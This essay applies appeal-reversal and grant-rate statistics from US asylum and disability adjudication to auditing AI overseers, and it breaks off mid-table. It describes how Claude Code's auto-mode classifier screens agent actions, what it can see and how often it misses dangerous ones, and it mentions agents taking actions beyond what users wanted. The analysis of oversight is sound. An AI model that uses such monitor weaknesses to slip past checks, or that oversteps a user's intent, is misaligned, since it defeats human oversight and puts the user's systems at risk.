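# Using reversal rates and disparity statistics to audit human and AI overseers

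## The three statistics and the overseers they are meant to grade

Courts and government agencies that decide many cases usually record how often a higher body overturned each judge, what share of applicants the judge approved, and how long the decisions took. Managers, legislators and reporters have long used these figures to grade judges. Companies that run AI systems now have similar figures on the people and models they rely on to approve or block what those systems do. It is an open question whether the figures measure how good an overseer is, in court or elsewhere.

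An overseer here is a person or a model that approves, blocks, flags or scores someone else's claim, action or output. An immigration judge is an overseer, and so is a program that screens the commands of an AI agent. An organisation with hundreds of overseers wants to know which of them make the most mistakes, but it usually has no answer key to check their decisions against. Nobody can look up whether an asylum applicant would have faced persecution at home. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a history of software tools at the US Social Security Administration, describes the accuracy of disability decisions as hard to verify because the agency's policies and the medical evidence leave room for interpretation. Reversal rates, approval rates and decision times don't require an answer key, and the organisation can compute them with little effort from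 records it already has.

### How asylum and disability cases move up

Most of the evidence on these figures comes from the American asylum and disability benefits systems, where judges decide cases quickly. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* reports that the average Social Security judge decided nearly 540 cases in 2013, more than two per working day, and the average immigration judge resolved matters for more than 1,000 people.

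An asylum claim can pass through four levels. Someone whom the government is not already trying to deport applies to a federal immigration agency, where an asylum officer decides whether to grant the claim. If the officer does not, the agency forwards the case to an immigration judge, who holds a hearing. People already in deportation proceedings start before the judge. (Under a rule that legal service groups are fighting in court, officers may skip the interview and send ineligible applicants straight to a judge, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Groups Can't Halt Rule Skipping Asylum Interviews*.)

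The losing side, whether applicant or government, may appeal a judge's decision to the Board of Immigration Appeals. The judges and the Board both belong to the Justice Department's Executive Office for Immigration Review. Only the applicant may appeal the Board's decision to a federal court of appeals, so that court can correct a wrong denial but never reviews a wrong grant. The Executive Office complained of this "peculiar asymmetry" in the preamble to its February 2026 appeal rules, *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026).

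Few asylum cases reach the courts of appeals. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) covers decisions from all four levels of the asylum system, including 140,000 by immigration judges over four and a half years (about 31,000 a year) and 4,215 by the courts of appeals over two years (about 2,100 a year).

The rules of appeal are also changing. Under the existing rules, the losing side has 30 days to appeal, and a single Board member usually decides (*Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). That member may affirm without writing an opinion if the result was right, any errors were harmless and the case raises no substantial new issue. In March, the court struck down much of the February rule because the department had skipped the required public comment. The department has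 since taken public comment and issued a final version. From December 17, 2026, most appellants will have 10 days to appeal, though most people denied asylum will keep 30 (Lerner, *The BIA Appeal Deadline Becomes 10 Days on December 17*, 2026). A Board member may then dismiss an appeal unless a majority of the permanent members votes to hear it.

A dismissal leaves the immigration judge's decision standing, so if the office counts dismissed appeals among the appeals decided, its judges' reversal rates will drop. If it leaves them out, the rates may well rise, since the Board will have picked the cases it thought worth hearing. Neither change would reflect a change in how the judges decide cases.

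In disability cases, a state agency makes the first decision, applying the federal definition of disability. A claimant who is denied can ask the agency to reconsider, then request a hearing before an administrative law judge, a Social Security employee who reviews the claim afresh and can take new evidence. The claimant can then appeal to the Appeals Council, also inside Social Security, and after that to a federal district court. The government cannot appeal to the court. In 2013 Social Security judges decided 629,337 claims, and claimants took 18,779 decisions to court, about 3%. A judge with an average caseload would have about 16 court cases a year, so a single reversal changes the judge's annual reversal rate by about six percentage points.

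The 3% are not a random sample either. Claimants choose them, just as immigrants choose which Board decisions to contest, and the choice depends on money and legal help as well as on the merits. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cited figures showing that only a third of people in deportation proceedings had a lawyer in 2024, and Congress has raised the fee for appealing to the Board to $900, with waivers for some.

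### An AI agent asking for permission

An AI oversight pipeline works similarly. An agent proposes an action or output, a person or a model approves or blocks it, and someone re-checks some of the decisions. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because the company has described its pipeline in detail.

Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused lines of work in a code repository. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those that match a pattern and proposes a command to delete them. In the older, manual mode, the program shows the command to the user, who approves or refuses it. In "auto mode", a second model, the classifier, decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 the classifier would decide by default in new sessions on several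 Anthropic plans.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the steps. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without approval. Most other actions go to the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. A fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags the command, a slower second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. The classifier would block the deletion in the example because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

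When an action is blocked, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. It may also ask the user for approval. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user about each action. This is the nearest thing in the pipeline to an appeal, but the number of blocks triggers it, whether or not anyone believes a block was wrong. Anthropic also had a model re-grade sessions afterwards that its safety systems had flagged, scoring how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

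### What each figure counts

The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that a second reviewer, such as an appeal board, a court, an auditor or another model, overturns or sends back. Sending a case back for a new decision is called a remand, and whether remands count as reversals greatly affects the rate. Most counts include them. In defending its February rule, the Executive Office for Immigration Review wrote that the Board had sustained only 123 of 55,065 appeals on the merits in about two years, or 0.2%, and inferred that the Board generally agrees with the judges. The office left out remands because the Board sometimes orders them for matters as routine as an outdated background check, but this also excluded cases in which the Board found fault with the judge and ordered a new decision. The *Comment from Former Appellate Immigration Judges* (2026), by former Board members,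 calls the department's statistics "misleading, or perhaps entirely false". In the disability courts, some remands do not reflect a judge's view, because in about 15% of cases the agency itself asks for the case back after concluding that it cannot defend the decision.

The grant rate is the share of cases that an overseer decides in the applicant's favour. In AI oversight, it is the approval rate. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Such a large gap within one group of people suggests that an approval rate depends heavily on what the overseer is reviewing.

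Dispersion, the spread of grant rates among overseers who receive comparable cases, is therefore more telling. Where a clerk assigns cases at random, two judges in the same office should see much the same mix over time, so the mix can't explain a lasting gap between their grant rates. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues measured dispersion by counting the officers and judges whose grant rates differed from their office's average by more than half of that average. If the average is 40%, that means anyone below 20% or above 60%. They found wide gaps even among judges in the same building.

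Time to decision depends on when the clock starts. In 2012 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the immigration office reported an average of 54 days for appeals before a single Board member, while the whole process took 372, because the office started counting partway through. Total time mostly reflects how long cases wait in the queue. To judge how carefully an overseer looked at a case, an auditor needs to know how many minutes or seconds the overseer spent on it, which agencies seldom record.

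### Errors, costs and validity

None of these figures is quality itself. An overseer can make two errors: a false approval, which passes something that should have stopped, and a false block, which stops something that should have passed. The false approval rate is the share of bad cases that get through, and the false block rate is the share of good cases that do not. If *p* is the share of bad cases, *a* and *b* are the two error rates in that order, and *A* and *B* are the costs of one error of each kind, the average cost of an overseer's errors per case is

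*p* × *a* × *A* + (1 − *p*) × *b* × *B*

An overseer is better when this number is lower. Anthropic published both rates for its classifier in March 2026. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. The table applies those rates to 10,000 actions, assuming 200 of them are dangerous.

| | Dangerous (200) | Harmless (9,800) |
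|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | 34 false approvals | 9,761 correct approvals |
| **Blocked** | 166 correct blocks | 39 false blocks |

The 17% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also took those cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

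Which overseer is better depends on how harmful each type of error is. The fast first stage alone misses fewer dangerous actions (6.6%) than the full pipeline but blocks 8.5% of harmless ones. On the same 10,000 actions, it would make about 13 false approvals and 833 false blocks. The full pipeline is better if a false approval is less than about 38 times as harmful as a false block, and the first stage alone is better above that ratio. A false block in Claude Code usually means one retry, whereas a false approval might delete a production database, so the ratio could easily be higher than 38 for some users and lower for others.

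This definition of quality is based only on outcomes, and it assumes that each case has a right one. Agencies often use a broader definition. Glaze and colleagues recount that the Social Security Appeals Council settled on defining a good decision as one that is factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and in line with policy. A judge can reach the right result in a decision that fails this test, and a reviewer who applies the test may well send the case back.

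A statistic is a valid measure of quality if, among overseers with comparable cases, those with better figures are those whose errors do less harm. It also should not change for unrelated reasons, such as a new appeal deadline or a stricter reviewer. The approval rate alone fails this test badly. The classifier in the table approves 98% of actions and stops 166 of the 200 dangerous ones. A program that blocked 205 of the 10,000 actions at random would also approve 98%, but it would stop only about 4 of the dangerous ones. Reversal rates have a different weakness because, as Glaze and colleagues point out, they vary with the reviewers as well as with the judges under review. Validity is a matter of degree, though, and a figure too rough to rank overseers might still be good enough to identify the worst of them.

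What holds for judges may not carry over to AI oversight, because the settings differ in several respects:

- A refused applicant can appeal, while a blocked agent usually just tries something else. A wrong block may therefore never enter a reversal rate.
- The harm from a false approval, such as a leaked password, may surface months later or never. Until then the approval looks like a correct one.
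- An auditor can run a model overseer on the same case many times and count how often the answer changes. A judge would remember the case.
- *Refugee Roulette* compared 225 immigration judges with one another, but one model may decide millions of cases. Small samples are then no longer a problem, but there are no colleagues to compare the model with, and any blind spot it has affects every case of that kind.

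## Formal analysis: what a reversal rate measures

An overseer's reversal rate depends on how often the overseer was wrong, which decisions the losing side appealed, and how the second reviewer treated those appeals. A short formula for denials separates these three factors. Denials are the only asylum and disability decisions that reach the federal courts, and a judge's wrong denial corresponds to a false block.

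For all the denials one judge makes, let

- *e* be the share that are wrong,
- *a_w* the chance that the claimant appeals a wrong denial,
- *a_r* the chance that the claimant appeals a right one,
- *s* the chance that the second reviewer overturns a wrong denial on appeal, and
- *f* the chance that the second reviewer overturns a right one.

Wrong denials under appeal then make up *e* × *a_w* of all the judge's denials, and right denials under appeal make up (1 − *e*) × *a_r*. The reversal rate is the share of these appeals that succeed:

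*R* = (*e* × *a_w* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *a_r* × *f*) / (*e* × *a_w* + (1 − *e*) × *a_r*)

Only *e* describes how accurately the judge decides. The two appeal chances depend mostly on the claimants, their lawyers and the cost of appealing, while *s* and *f* depend mostly on the reviewer. The judge has some influence over all four, for example through how complete the hearing record is.

Even *e* depends on the mix of cases. In the earlier table of 10,000 agent actions, the Claude Code classifier blocked 205, of which 39 were harmless, so *e* was 19%. If only 20 of the actions had been dangerous instead of 200, the classifier would have blocked about 17 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones at the same error rates, and *e* would have been about 71%.

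The formula is easier to read in another form. If *w* is the share of appeals that contest a wrong denial, then

*R* = *f* + *w* × (*s* − *f*), where *w* / (1 − *w*) = *e* / (1 − *e*) × *a_w* / *a_r*

If the reviewer overturns wrong denials more often than right ones, *R* lies between *f* and *s*. A judge who never errs still has a reversal rate of *f*. *R* depends on *a_w* and *a_r* only through their ratio, so a fee that halved both would leave *R* unchanged.

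### A worse judge with a better rate

Suppose two judges each decide 1,000 cases. Judge A denies 400, 40 of them wrongly. Claimants appeal 80% of A's wrong denials and 30% of the correct ones, and the reviewer overturns 70% of the wrong denials that are appealed.

Judge B decides quickly on thin records and denies 800 cases, 240 of them wrongly. Few claimants find a lawyer in time, so claimants appeal only 10% of B's denials, at the same rate for right and wrong ones. The files contain little that would reveal a mistake, and the reviewer overturns only 35% of the wrong denials on appeal. For both judges, the reviewer also overturns 5% of the right denials on appeal.

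| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 400 | 800 |
| Wrong denials | 40 | 240 |
| Appeals against wrong denials | 32 | 24 |
| Appeals against right denials | 108 | 56 |
| Expected reversals | 27.8 | 11.2 |
| **Reversal rate** | **19.9%** | **14.0%** |
| Wrong denials left standing | 17.6 | 231.6 |

B makes six times as many wrong denials as A but has the lower reversal rate. After the appeals, B has 13 times as many wrong denials still in force.

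This result requires both distortions. B's rate would be 24.5% if the reviewer caught B's errors as often as A's, and 21% if B's claimants were as selective as A's. Either change would put B above A, as it should be. The combination is plausible, though. Research by David Hausman, described in Stanford News (2015), found that harsher immigration judges also tend to decide faster, which keeps people from finding a lawyer and appealing. In disability cases, thin records might instead make reversal more likely. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* notes that some courts fault a judge who requested medical records by subpoena but did not enforce the request.

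Dividing reversals by all denials, instead of by appeals, makes the comparison worse. A's figure becomes 7% and B's 1.4%.

An auditor also cannot determine *e* from the appeal records. Even if the reviewer is always right, the auditor knows only that about 28 of A's 400 denials were wrong and 112 were right. Nobody checked the other 260, so the true share of wrong denials could be anything from 7% to 72%. For B the range is 1% to 91%. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. They face it when only some patients receive the definitive test for a disease, usually those whom a doctor already suspected of having it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

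### Errors that nobody appeals

If A and B drew comparable cases, both caseloads contain the same number of deserving claims. A denied 40 of those and B denied 240, so A granted 200 more deserving claims. But A granted 400 more claims in all, so A must also have granted 200 more claims to people who did not qualify. The two judges therefore make the same total number of errors, and A is better only if a wrong denial does more harm than a wrong grant.

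If only claimants can appeal, none of those 200 wrong grants can affect A's reversal rate. In *Martinez v. Astrue* (2011), a disability case, a federal appeals court explained that courts cannot assess the agency's error rate from the cases they see, partly because wrong grants don't reach them and partly because claimants' lawyers are cautious about which cases they bring.

An overseer who approves everything has no reversals. David Daugherty, a Social Security judge in West Virginia, came close in fiscal year 2010, when he granted benefits in 1,280 of 1,284 cases. At most four of those decisions could have gone to court. He later admitted taking kickbacks from a lawyer whose clients he approved. A program that approved all 10,000 agent actions in the earlier table would also leave no blocks to contest, and it would let through all 200 dangerous actions.

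The government can also appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, so wrong grants can lead to reversals too. The formula for grants uses different probabilities of appeal and reversal. A judge's overall reversal rate is the average of the rates for denials and grants, weighted by how often each side appeals. If the government rarely appeals, the overall rate still provides little information about grants.

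One-sided appeals can also change how an overseer decides. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) models an unbiased trial judge who dislikes being overturned. If the dislike is strong enough, the judge's decisions favour litigants with more resources, presumably because they are better able to appeal. In the model, such appeals can also let judges put less effort into deciding correctly. An AI overseer trained to minimise reversals would probably approve too much if users contested only blocks.

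Outcomes can expose an overseer's false approvals but not its false blocks, because a blocked command never runs and nobody sees whether it would have done damage. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody can learn whether a defendant jailed until trial would have skipped it if released. Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. Appeals by blocked users can expose false blocks, but they miss false approvals.

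### What the study of lawsuits adds

Legal scholars have studied a related selection problem in civil lawsuits for four decades. Many lawsuits settle, and Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that those that go to trial are "neither a random nor a representative sample" of all disputes.

Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain the model behind the argument. Each case is a point on a line, placed by how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the legal standard. The plaintiff wins every case on one side of the standard and loses every case on the other, but both parties estimate the case's position with some error. They go to trial only if

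*P_p* − *P_d* > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

where *P_p* and *P_d* are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win, *C* and *S* are the combined costs of a trial and of a settlement, and *J* is the sum at stake. In other words, the plaintiff must be more optimistic than the defendant by enough to justify the extra cost of a trial.

Such disagreements are much larger in close cases. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case falls exactly on the standard, and the defendant thinks it falls one standard error below. They then estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and 16%. If they instead place the case two and three standard errors below the standard, both think the plaintiff will almost certainly lose. Their estimates differ by only about two percentage points, so they will probably settle. Trials therefore consist largely of close cases. If both sides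 have the same amount at stake, the plaintiff's win rate approaches 50% as the parties' estimates become more accurate, whatever the law or the mix of disputes.

The model applies only partly to appeals of agency denials. If claimants appealed only close calls, as the model predicts, a careless judge and a careful one could have similar reversal rates. But an agency does not usually bargain with a claimant over a denial, and a claimant with an obviously good case has every reason to appeal. The closest equivalent to a settlement is the agency's practice of asking for a case back when the denial is hard to defend, and most counts include those cases as reversals.

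The 50% prediction has also done badly in practice. Klerman and Lee report that nearly all studies of win rates at trial find a rate other than 50%, although many of the studies could not test the prediction properly. The claim that tried cases are unrepresentative has held up much better, but the direction of the selection varies. David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts review malpractice files and found that 10% of claims involving a medical error went to trial, against 23% of claims without one. In thirteenth-century English prosecutions, by contrast, juries found defendants guilty in 82% of the cases that had not settled and 37% of those that had. An auditor therefore can't assume that people contest either the worst decisions or the best ones.

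Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, gives a reason to expect *a_w* to be higher than *a_r*. Losing litigants often know something about whether the judge was wrong, and an appeals system uses that knowledge while the higher court hears only some of the cases. This helps correct errors, but it can make the reversal rate less informative. In the extreme case where claimants appeal only wrong denials, *a_r* is zero and *R* equals *s* for every judge with any appeals. A judge with two wrong denials and a judge with two hundred would then have the same expected reversal rate, although the number of appeals would distinguish them.

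Scholars still disagree about how much anyone can infer from a selected sample. Priest and Klein thought that selection was too strong for win rates at trial to show anything about the law. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, replied that selection is only partial, so a change in the win rate may still reflect a change in the legal standard. Gelbach (2016) called this view "unduly optimistic" and argued that, under quite general assumptions, any win rate is possible. Comparisons between overseers depend mainly on whether selection works the same way for each of them. If it does, it distorts everyone's rate but need not change their order.

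### What the reviewer contributes

California's Supreme Court is an extreme example of how much *s* and *f* can change. Between 1979 and 1986, under Chief Justice Rose Bird, the court overturned 55 of the 66 death sentences it reviewed, or 83%. After voters removed her, the court under her successor overturned only 15%, according to *A broken system* (Gelman, Liebman and colleagues, 2003), which treats both periods as anomalies. Still, the state's trial courts are unlikely to have improved so much in so little time.

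Workload has a smaller effect on reversal rates. *Statistical Precedent* (Copus, 2020) cites a study of two federal appeals courts in which reversal rates in civil cases fell as the courts took on more immigration appeals.

The standard of review, meaning how wrong a decision must be before the reviewer may overturn it, also differs between systems. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* reports that federal courts send back a much smaller share of immigration cases than of disability cases, and have very narrow powers to review immigration judges' decisions. A difference in reversal rates between the two systems would therefore partly reflect their legal rules.

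Selection also affects the reviewers' judgment. Federal judges see only the claims that Social Security's administrative law judges (ALJs) denied, so a claim that looks weak next to the agency's whole caseload may look fairly strong to them, which would raise *f*. One ALJ told the study's researchers that federal judges would understand borderline denials better "if federal judges saw more of what ALJs grant". On the other hand, federal judges have more time for each case, and the agency's chief judge conceded in 2007 that most reversals and remands happened because the decisions did not follow the agency's own policy.

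Reviewers might also treat some judges differently from others. *Is Justice Really Blind?* (2024) examined about 1,500 federal trial judges and found that higher courts were up to 10 percentage points more likely to overturn decisions by African-American judges than decisions by similar white judges. The comparison controlled for party, qualifications, experience and jurisdiction. Any of the five terms in the formula, including reviewer bias, could produce such a gap, and reversal rates alone cannot show which one did. An agency that disciplined judges whose reversal rates exceeded a fixed threshold would punish some of them because of this gap, whatever its cause.

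Death sentences are reviewed routinely, so there is almost no selection by claimants. When *a_w* and *a_r* are equal, the formula reduces to *e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *f*. Gelman and colleagues studied 5,826 death sentences from 1973 to 1995 and estimated that courts would overturn 68% over three stages of review. At the third stage, federal courts overturned 40% of the sentences that state courts had already upheld twice. That rate is consistent with either state courts missing many errors or federal courts being too quick to find them.

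Retrials provide some evidence from outside the reviewing courts. After reversals at the second stage, 82% of retrials ended without a new death sentence, and 9% ended in acquittal. This suggests that most of these reversals concerned something important, although prosecutors may also settle for less after many years. Latzer and Cauthen (2001) called the 68% figure misleading because it combines reversals of the conviction with reversals of the sentence alone.

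Definitions cause problems in ordinary cases too. The legal data scientist Daily compared reversal rates among federal trial judges and counted partial reversals as reversals. He called the rate "an imperfect proxy for quality", partly because a judge may correctly apply a precedent that the higher court then abandons.

### Small numbers

Reversal rates based on few appeals are also noisy. *Returned* (Morrissey and Schroeder, 2020), a San Diego Union-Tribune analysis of asylum cases from 2009 to 2018, included only judges with at least 25 appeals. It found that the Board had overturned more than one in five of these judges at least 20% of the time. A law professor told Morrissey and Schroeder that 20% is a common threshold for a red flag.

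Suppose a judge's true reversal rate, the one that would emerge over thousands of appeals, is 15%. With 25 appeals, the judge reaches the threshold at five reversals. If each appeal succeeds independently with a chance of 15%, the probability of five or more is

1 − Σ (25 choose *k*) × 0.15^*k* × 0.85^(25 − *k*), summed over *k* = 0 to 4, ≈ 0.32

A judge whose true reversal rate is safely below the threshold gets flagged about a third of the time. A judge whose true rate is 25% is not flagged about 21% of the time. The average Social Security judge takes about a year and a half to accumulate 25 court cases.

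If every judge had a true rate of 15% and exactly 25 appeals, about a third of them would reach 20% by luck. The newspaper's finding that more than one in five judges reached 20% is therefore weak evidence that the judges differ at all, though it is stronger if many of them had far more than 25 appeals. The newspaper also found four judges with rates of 40% or higher. Chance is a much weaker explanation for those rates, because a judge with a true rate of 15% and 25 appeals would reach 40% only about 0.2% of the time.

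With more appeals, the chance of falsely flagging the 15% judge falls, to 21% with 50 appeals and 11% with 100. Daily required at least 50 appeals per judge and had an average of 288, at which the chance is about 1%. But a larger sample doesn't correct for selection. Even with a million appeals, Judge B would have a reversal rate of 14% and Judge A 19.9%.

### When the ranking is right

A reversal rate puts overseers in the correct order of *e* under these conditions:

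- The ratio of *a_w* to *a_r* is the same for all of them.
- The reviewers apply the same *s* and *f* to all of them, and *s* is higher than *f*.
- Each overseer has enough appeals for the differences to exceed the noise.

Ranking overseers by *e* ranks them by quality only if they also have comparable cases and the errors in their approvals are either similar or found another way. Even then, *e* is the share of denials that are wrong, so an overseer with 20 wrong denials out of 100 has a higher *e* than one with 40 out of 400, despite wrongly refusing half as many people.

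Randomly assigning cases and reviewers achieves some of this, but it does not equalise the appeal ratio or the quality of the record across judges, because a judge can affect both.

Reversal rates can still reflect large differences in accuracy when the assumptions are moderately violated. With the same *s* and *f*, a judge whose denials are wrong 30% of the time will have a higher reversal rate than one whose denials are wrong 10% of the time, unless the more accurate judge's ratio of *a_w* to *a_r* is nearly four times as high. If the error rates are 12% and 10%, a ratio 23% higher is enough to give the more accurate judge the higher reversal rate. Reversal rates are therefore better suited to finding very bad overseers than to ranking ordinary ones, although they can miss even a very bad one, as they do with Judge B.

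An organisation that oversees AI systems can meet more of the conditions by design. It can send a random sample of blocks to the second reviewer, which makes *a_w* and *a_r* equal, and do the same for approvals. It can also use the same reviewer for every overseer, although a reviewing model may share some overseers' blind spots and so have a lower *s* for those overseers than for others.

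## Formal analysis: what a gap in approval rates measures

Comparing grant rates avoids selection into appeal because it uses every decision an overseer makes. But even with random assignment, a gap between two judges' grant rates doesn't show how often they would decide the same case differently, or which of them would be wrong.

*Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman 2014) works out how much grant rates alone can reveal about inconsistency and indeterminacy. Fischman defines inconsistency as the chance that two judges would decide the same case differently, and indeterminacy as the share of cases in which the law does not require one particular answer.

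### The least and the most that two overseers can disagree

Suppose two judges each grant 50% of their cases. They might grant the same half and never disagree, grant opposite halves and always disagree, or both toss coins. The gap in grant rates is zero in all three situations, and the records do not show which one holds because only one judge decides each case.

If the judges' grant rates on comparable cases are *p* and *q*, their inconsistency lies between

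|*p* − *q*| and min(*p* + *q*, 2 − *p* − *q*)

If two judges would grant 20% and 35% of the same set of cases, they disagree least when the stricter one grants only cases that the other would grant too. They then disagree about 15% of cases. They disagree most when they would never grant the same case, and then they disagree about 20% + 35% = 55% of cases.

 If the rates add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable, and the second expression sets the limit.

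When several judges vote on the same case, we can see where in this range their actual disagreement falls. In Fischman's example, US Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time between 2000 and 2009, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg did so 62% of the time. Those rates are consistent with disagreement in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases, and the two justices actually disagreed in 41%.

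Sigstad's *Monotonicity among Judges* examines judicial panels in Brazil and the United States. Two judges on a São Paulo appeal court, Castro and Coelho, sided with the prosecution about 73% and 83% of the time, so they could have disagreed in 10% to 44% of cases. In the 59 cases they decided together, Coelho was stricter in 14% and Castro in 3%, so they disagreed in 17%, much closer to the lower limit than to the upper one. However, judges on a panel usually discuss the case and may compromise, so judges who work alone could disagree more.

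Two judges disagree more often than the gap in their approval rates indicates when the generally stricter judge is sometimes the more lenient one. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026), a summary of Sigstad's research, gives the example of a judge who is tough on drug offences but lenient towards white-collar crime. Among the cases that divided the judges, Sigstad found at least one such reversal in 35% at the São Paulo court, 42% at the US Supreme Court and 49% at Brazil's Superior Court. The strictest and most lenient members of a panel rarely swapped places, doing so in 4.3% of cases at the São Paulo court and even fewer at the other two. The gap in rates is therefore a fairly good guide to who will be stricter in a particular case when it is large, but a poor one when it is small.

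An auditor can narrow the range by splitting the cases into types. Suppose half of all cases are of type X and half are of type Y. One judge grants 90% of X and 10% of Y, and the other grants 10% of X and 90% of Y. Both grant 50% of cases overall, which is consistent with any level of disagreement from 0% to 100%. Within each type, however, their rates differ by 80 percentage points, so they must disagree in at least 80% of cases. For AI overseers, the types might be file deletions, network requests and purchases.

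The range is also narrow when nearly all decisions go the same way, but in that case a narrow range reveals little about their quality. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) applies the same mathematics to agreement among immigration judges. In New York, the grant rates guarantee agreement with colleagues in only about a third to a half of cases, depending on the judge. In a Los Angeles court with low grant rates, the guaranteed agreement is always above 70%.

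AI overseers that approve almost everything are an extreme case. The Claude Code classifier would agree on about 96% of actions with a program that blocked the same number at random, even though only about four of the 205 actions each one blocked would be the same. A high rate of agreement between two such overseers is therefore weak evidence that either is any good.

### Wrong decisions or open questions

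When two judges would decide a case differently, either one of them is wrong or the law allows both answers. Grant rates cannot show which is true, but they limit the possible combinations of error and legally permitted disagreement.

Suppose the law requires a grant in a share *g* of cases, allows either decision in a share *i*, and requires denial in the rest. A judge who never errs grants all of the required cases and any number of the open ones, so the judge's grant rate is between *g* and *g* + *i*. If a judge's grant rate *p* is below *g*, the judge has wrongly denied at least *g* − *p* of all cases, and if *p* is above *g* + *i*, the judge has wrongly granted at least *p* − *g* − *i*.

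Fischman illustrates this with an imaginary court of seven judges, who share the cases equally and grant 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of them. The smallest possible inconsistency is 21%, the average gap in grant rates within the 21 pairs of judges. The largest is 50.5%, which occurs when the judges spread their grants as evenly as possible, so that two or three of the seven would grant any given case.

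If every case has one right answer, *i* is zero. The average error is then smallest when the correct grant rate equals that of the median judge, 30%. The other six judges miss that rate by 20, 10, 5, 5, 20 and 30 percentage points, and the total divided by seven is 12.9%. The more cases the law leaves open, the less error the gaps imply:

| Share of cases with no single right answer | Smallest possible average error |
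|---|---|
| 0% | 12.9% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 40% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0% |

The error disappears at 50% because that is the gap between the strictest and the most lenient judge.

These figures are minimums, calculated by assuming that the judges rank the cases in the same order and that the median judge has the right grant rate. If 60% of applicants deserved asylum, the most lenient judge could decide every case correctly, while the median judge would be wrong in at least 30% of cases and the court as a whole in at least 27%. An auditor who flags the overseers furthest from the average assumes that the average is about right.

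The grant rates are also consistent with far more error than the minimum. If every case has one right answer, the seven judges could be wrong in as many as 87% of cases. Most of them would have to be wrong about most cases, which is implausible in a working court, but grant rates alone cannot rule it out.

Indeterminacy is also a practical problem for AI overseers, especially models that score other models' output. Under an instruction such as "flag rude replies", there are many replies that a reasonable person could either flag or pass. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) tested what happens when developers ignore this indeterminacy in choosing a scoring model. The usual validation methods selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for more than one right rating.

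### Chinese asylum claims in New York

In the working paper that preceded his article, Fischman applied these methods to 2,593 asylum claims that New York immigration judges decided in 2003. To make the cases as comparable as possible, he included only Chinese applicants who had applied for asylum before the government tried to deport them. He left out those who first applied during deportation proceedings because many were in detention and the court may not have assigned their cases at random.

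He also counted abandoned and withdrawn claims as denials. Applicants abandoned or withdrew their claims more often when they drew a strict judge, so leaving these claims out would have hidden part of the difference between judges.

Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, the grant rate ranged from 2% to 89%, and the judges were spread fairly evenly across that range. The rates imply an average inconsistency between 28.8% and 51.7%, which is the share of results that would have changed if the court had reassigned every case to another judge at random. The upper limit rules out very little, since judges who tossed coins would disagree 50% of the time.

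If every claim had one right answer, the judges decided at least 20% of them wrongly. If 20% of the claims had no single right answer, the judges decided at least 10% of all the claims wrongly. The judges could all have avoided error only if the law left at least 84% of the claims without a single right answer.

The working paper gives a 99% confidence interval of 26.6% to 51.7% for inconsistency, but warns of problems with the method behind it. Fischman expected the corrections to matter little, and with gaps this large they probably do. The more important uncertainty is about the law. The same figures imply many errors if "well-founded fear of persecution" has a definite meaning, but are consistent with few if the phrase leaves most cases to the judge's discretion.

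The distinction affects the remedy. Better training and closer review should reduce errors in cases that have a right answer. Fischman points out that where the law allows either answer, it is less obvious why an appeal court or a better-trained judge should be the one to choose. An AI company is in a stronger position than an immigration court because it writes its own rules. If its overseers disagree about whether an agent may delete old branches, the company can decide and tell them.

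### Threshold and discrimination

Even when every case has a right answer, two overseers can have different approval rates for two reasons. One may demand stronger evidence before blocking, which is a difference in threshold. Or one may be better at telling good cases from bad ones, which is a difference in discrimination.

Suppose 10% of an agent's actions are harmful. An overseer scores each action by how suspicious it looks. The scores of harmless actions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful actions are normally distributed with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The overseer blocks every action that scores above a threshold.

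With a threshold of 1, the overseer blocks 84.1% of harmful actions and 15.9% of harmless ones, so the block rate is

0.1 × 84.1% + 0.9 × 15.9% = 22.7%

With a threshold of 2, the overseer blocks 50% of harmful actions and 2.3% of harmless ones, and its overall block rate falls to 7.0%. The table uses 10,000 actions to compare the overseer at both thresholds with a program that blocks 22.7% of actions at random.

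| | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Random |
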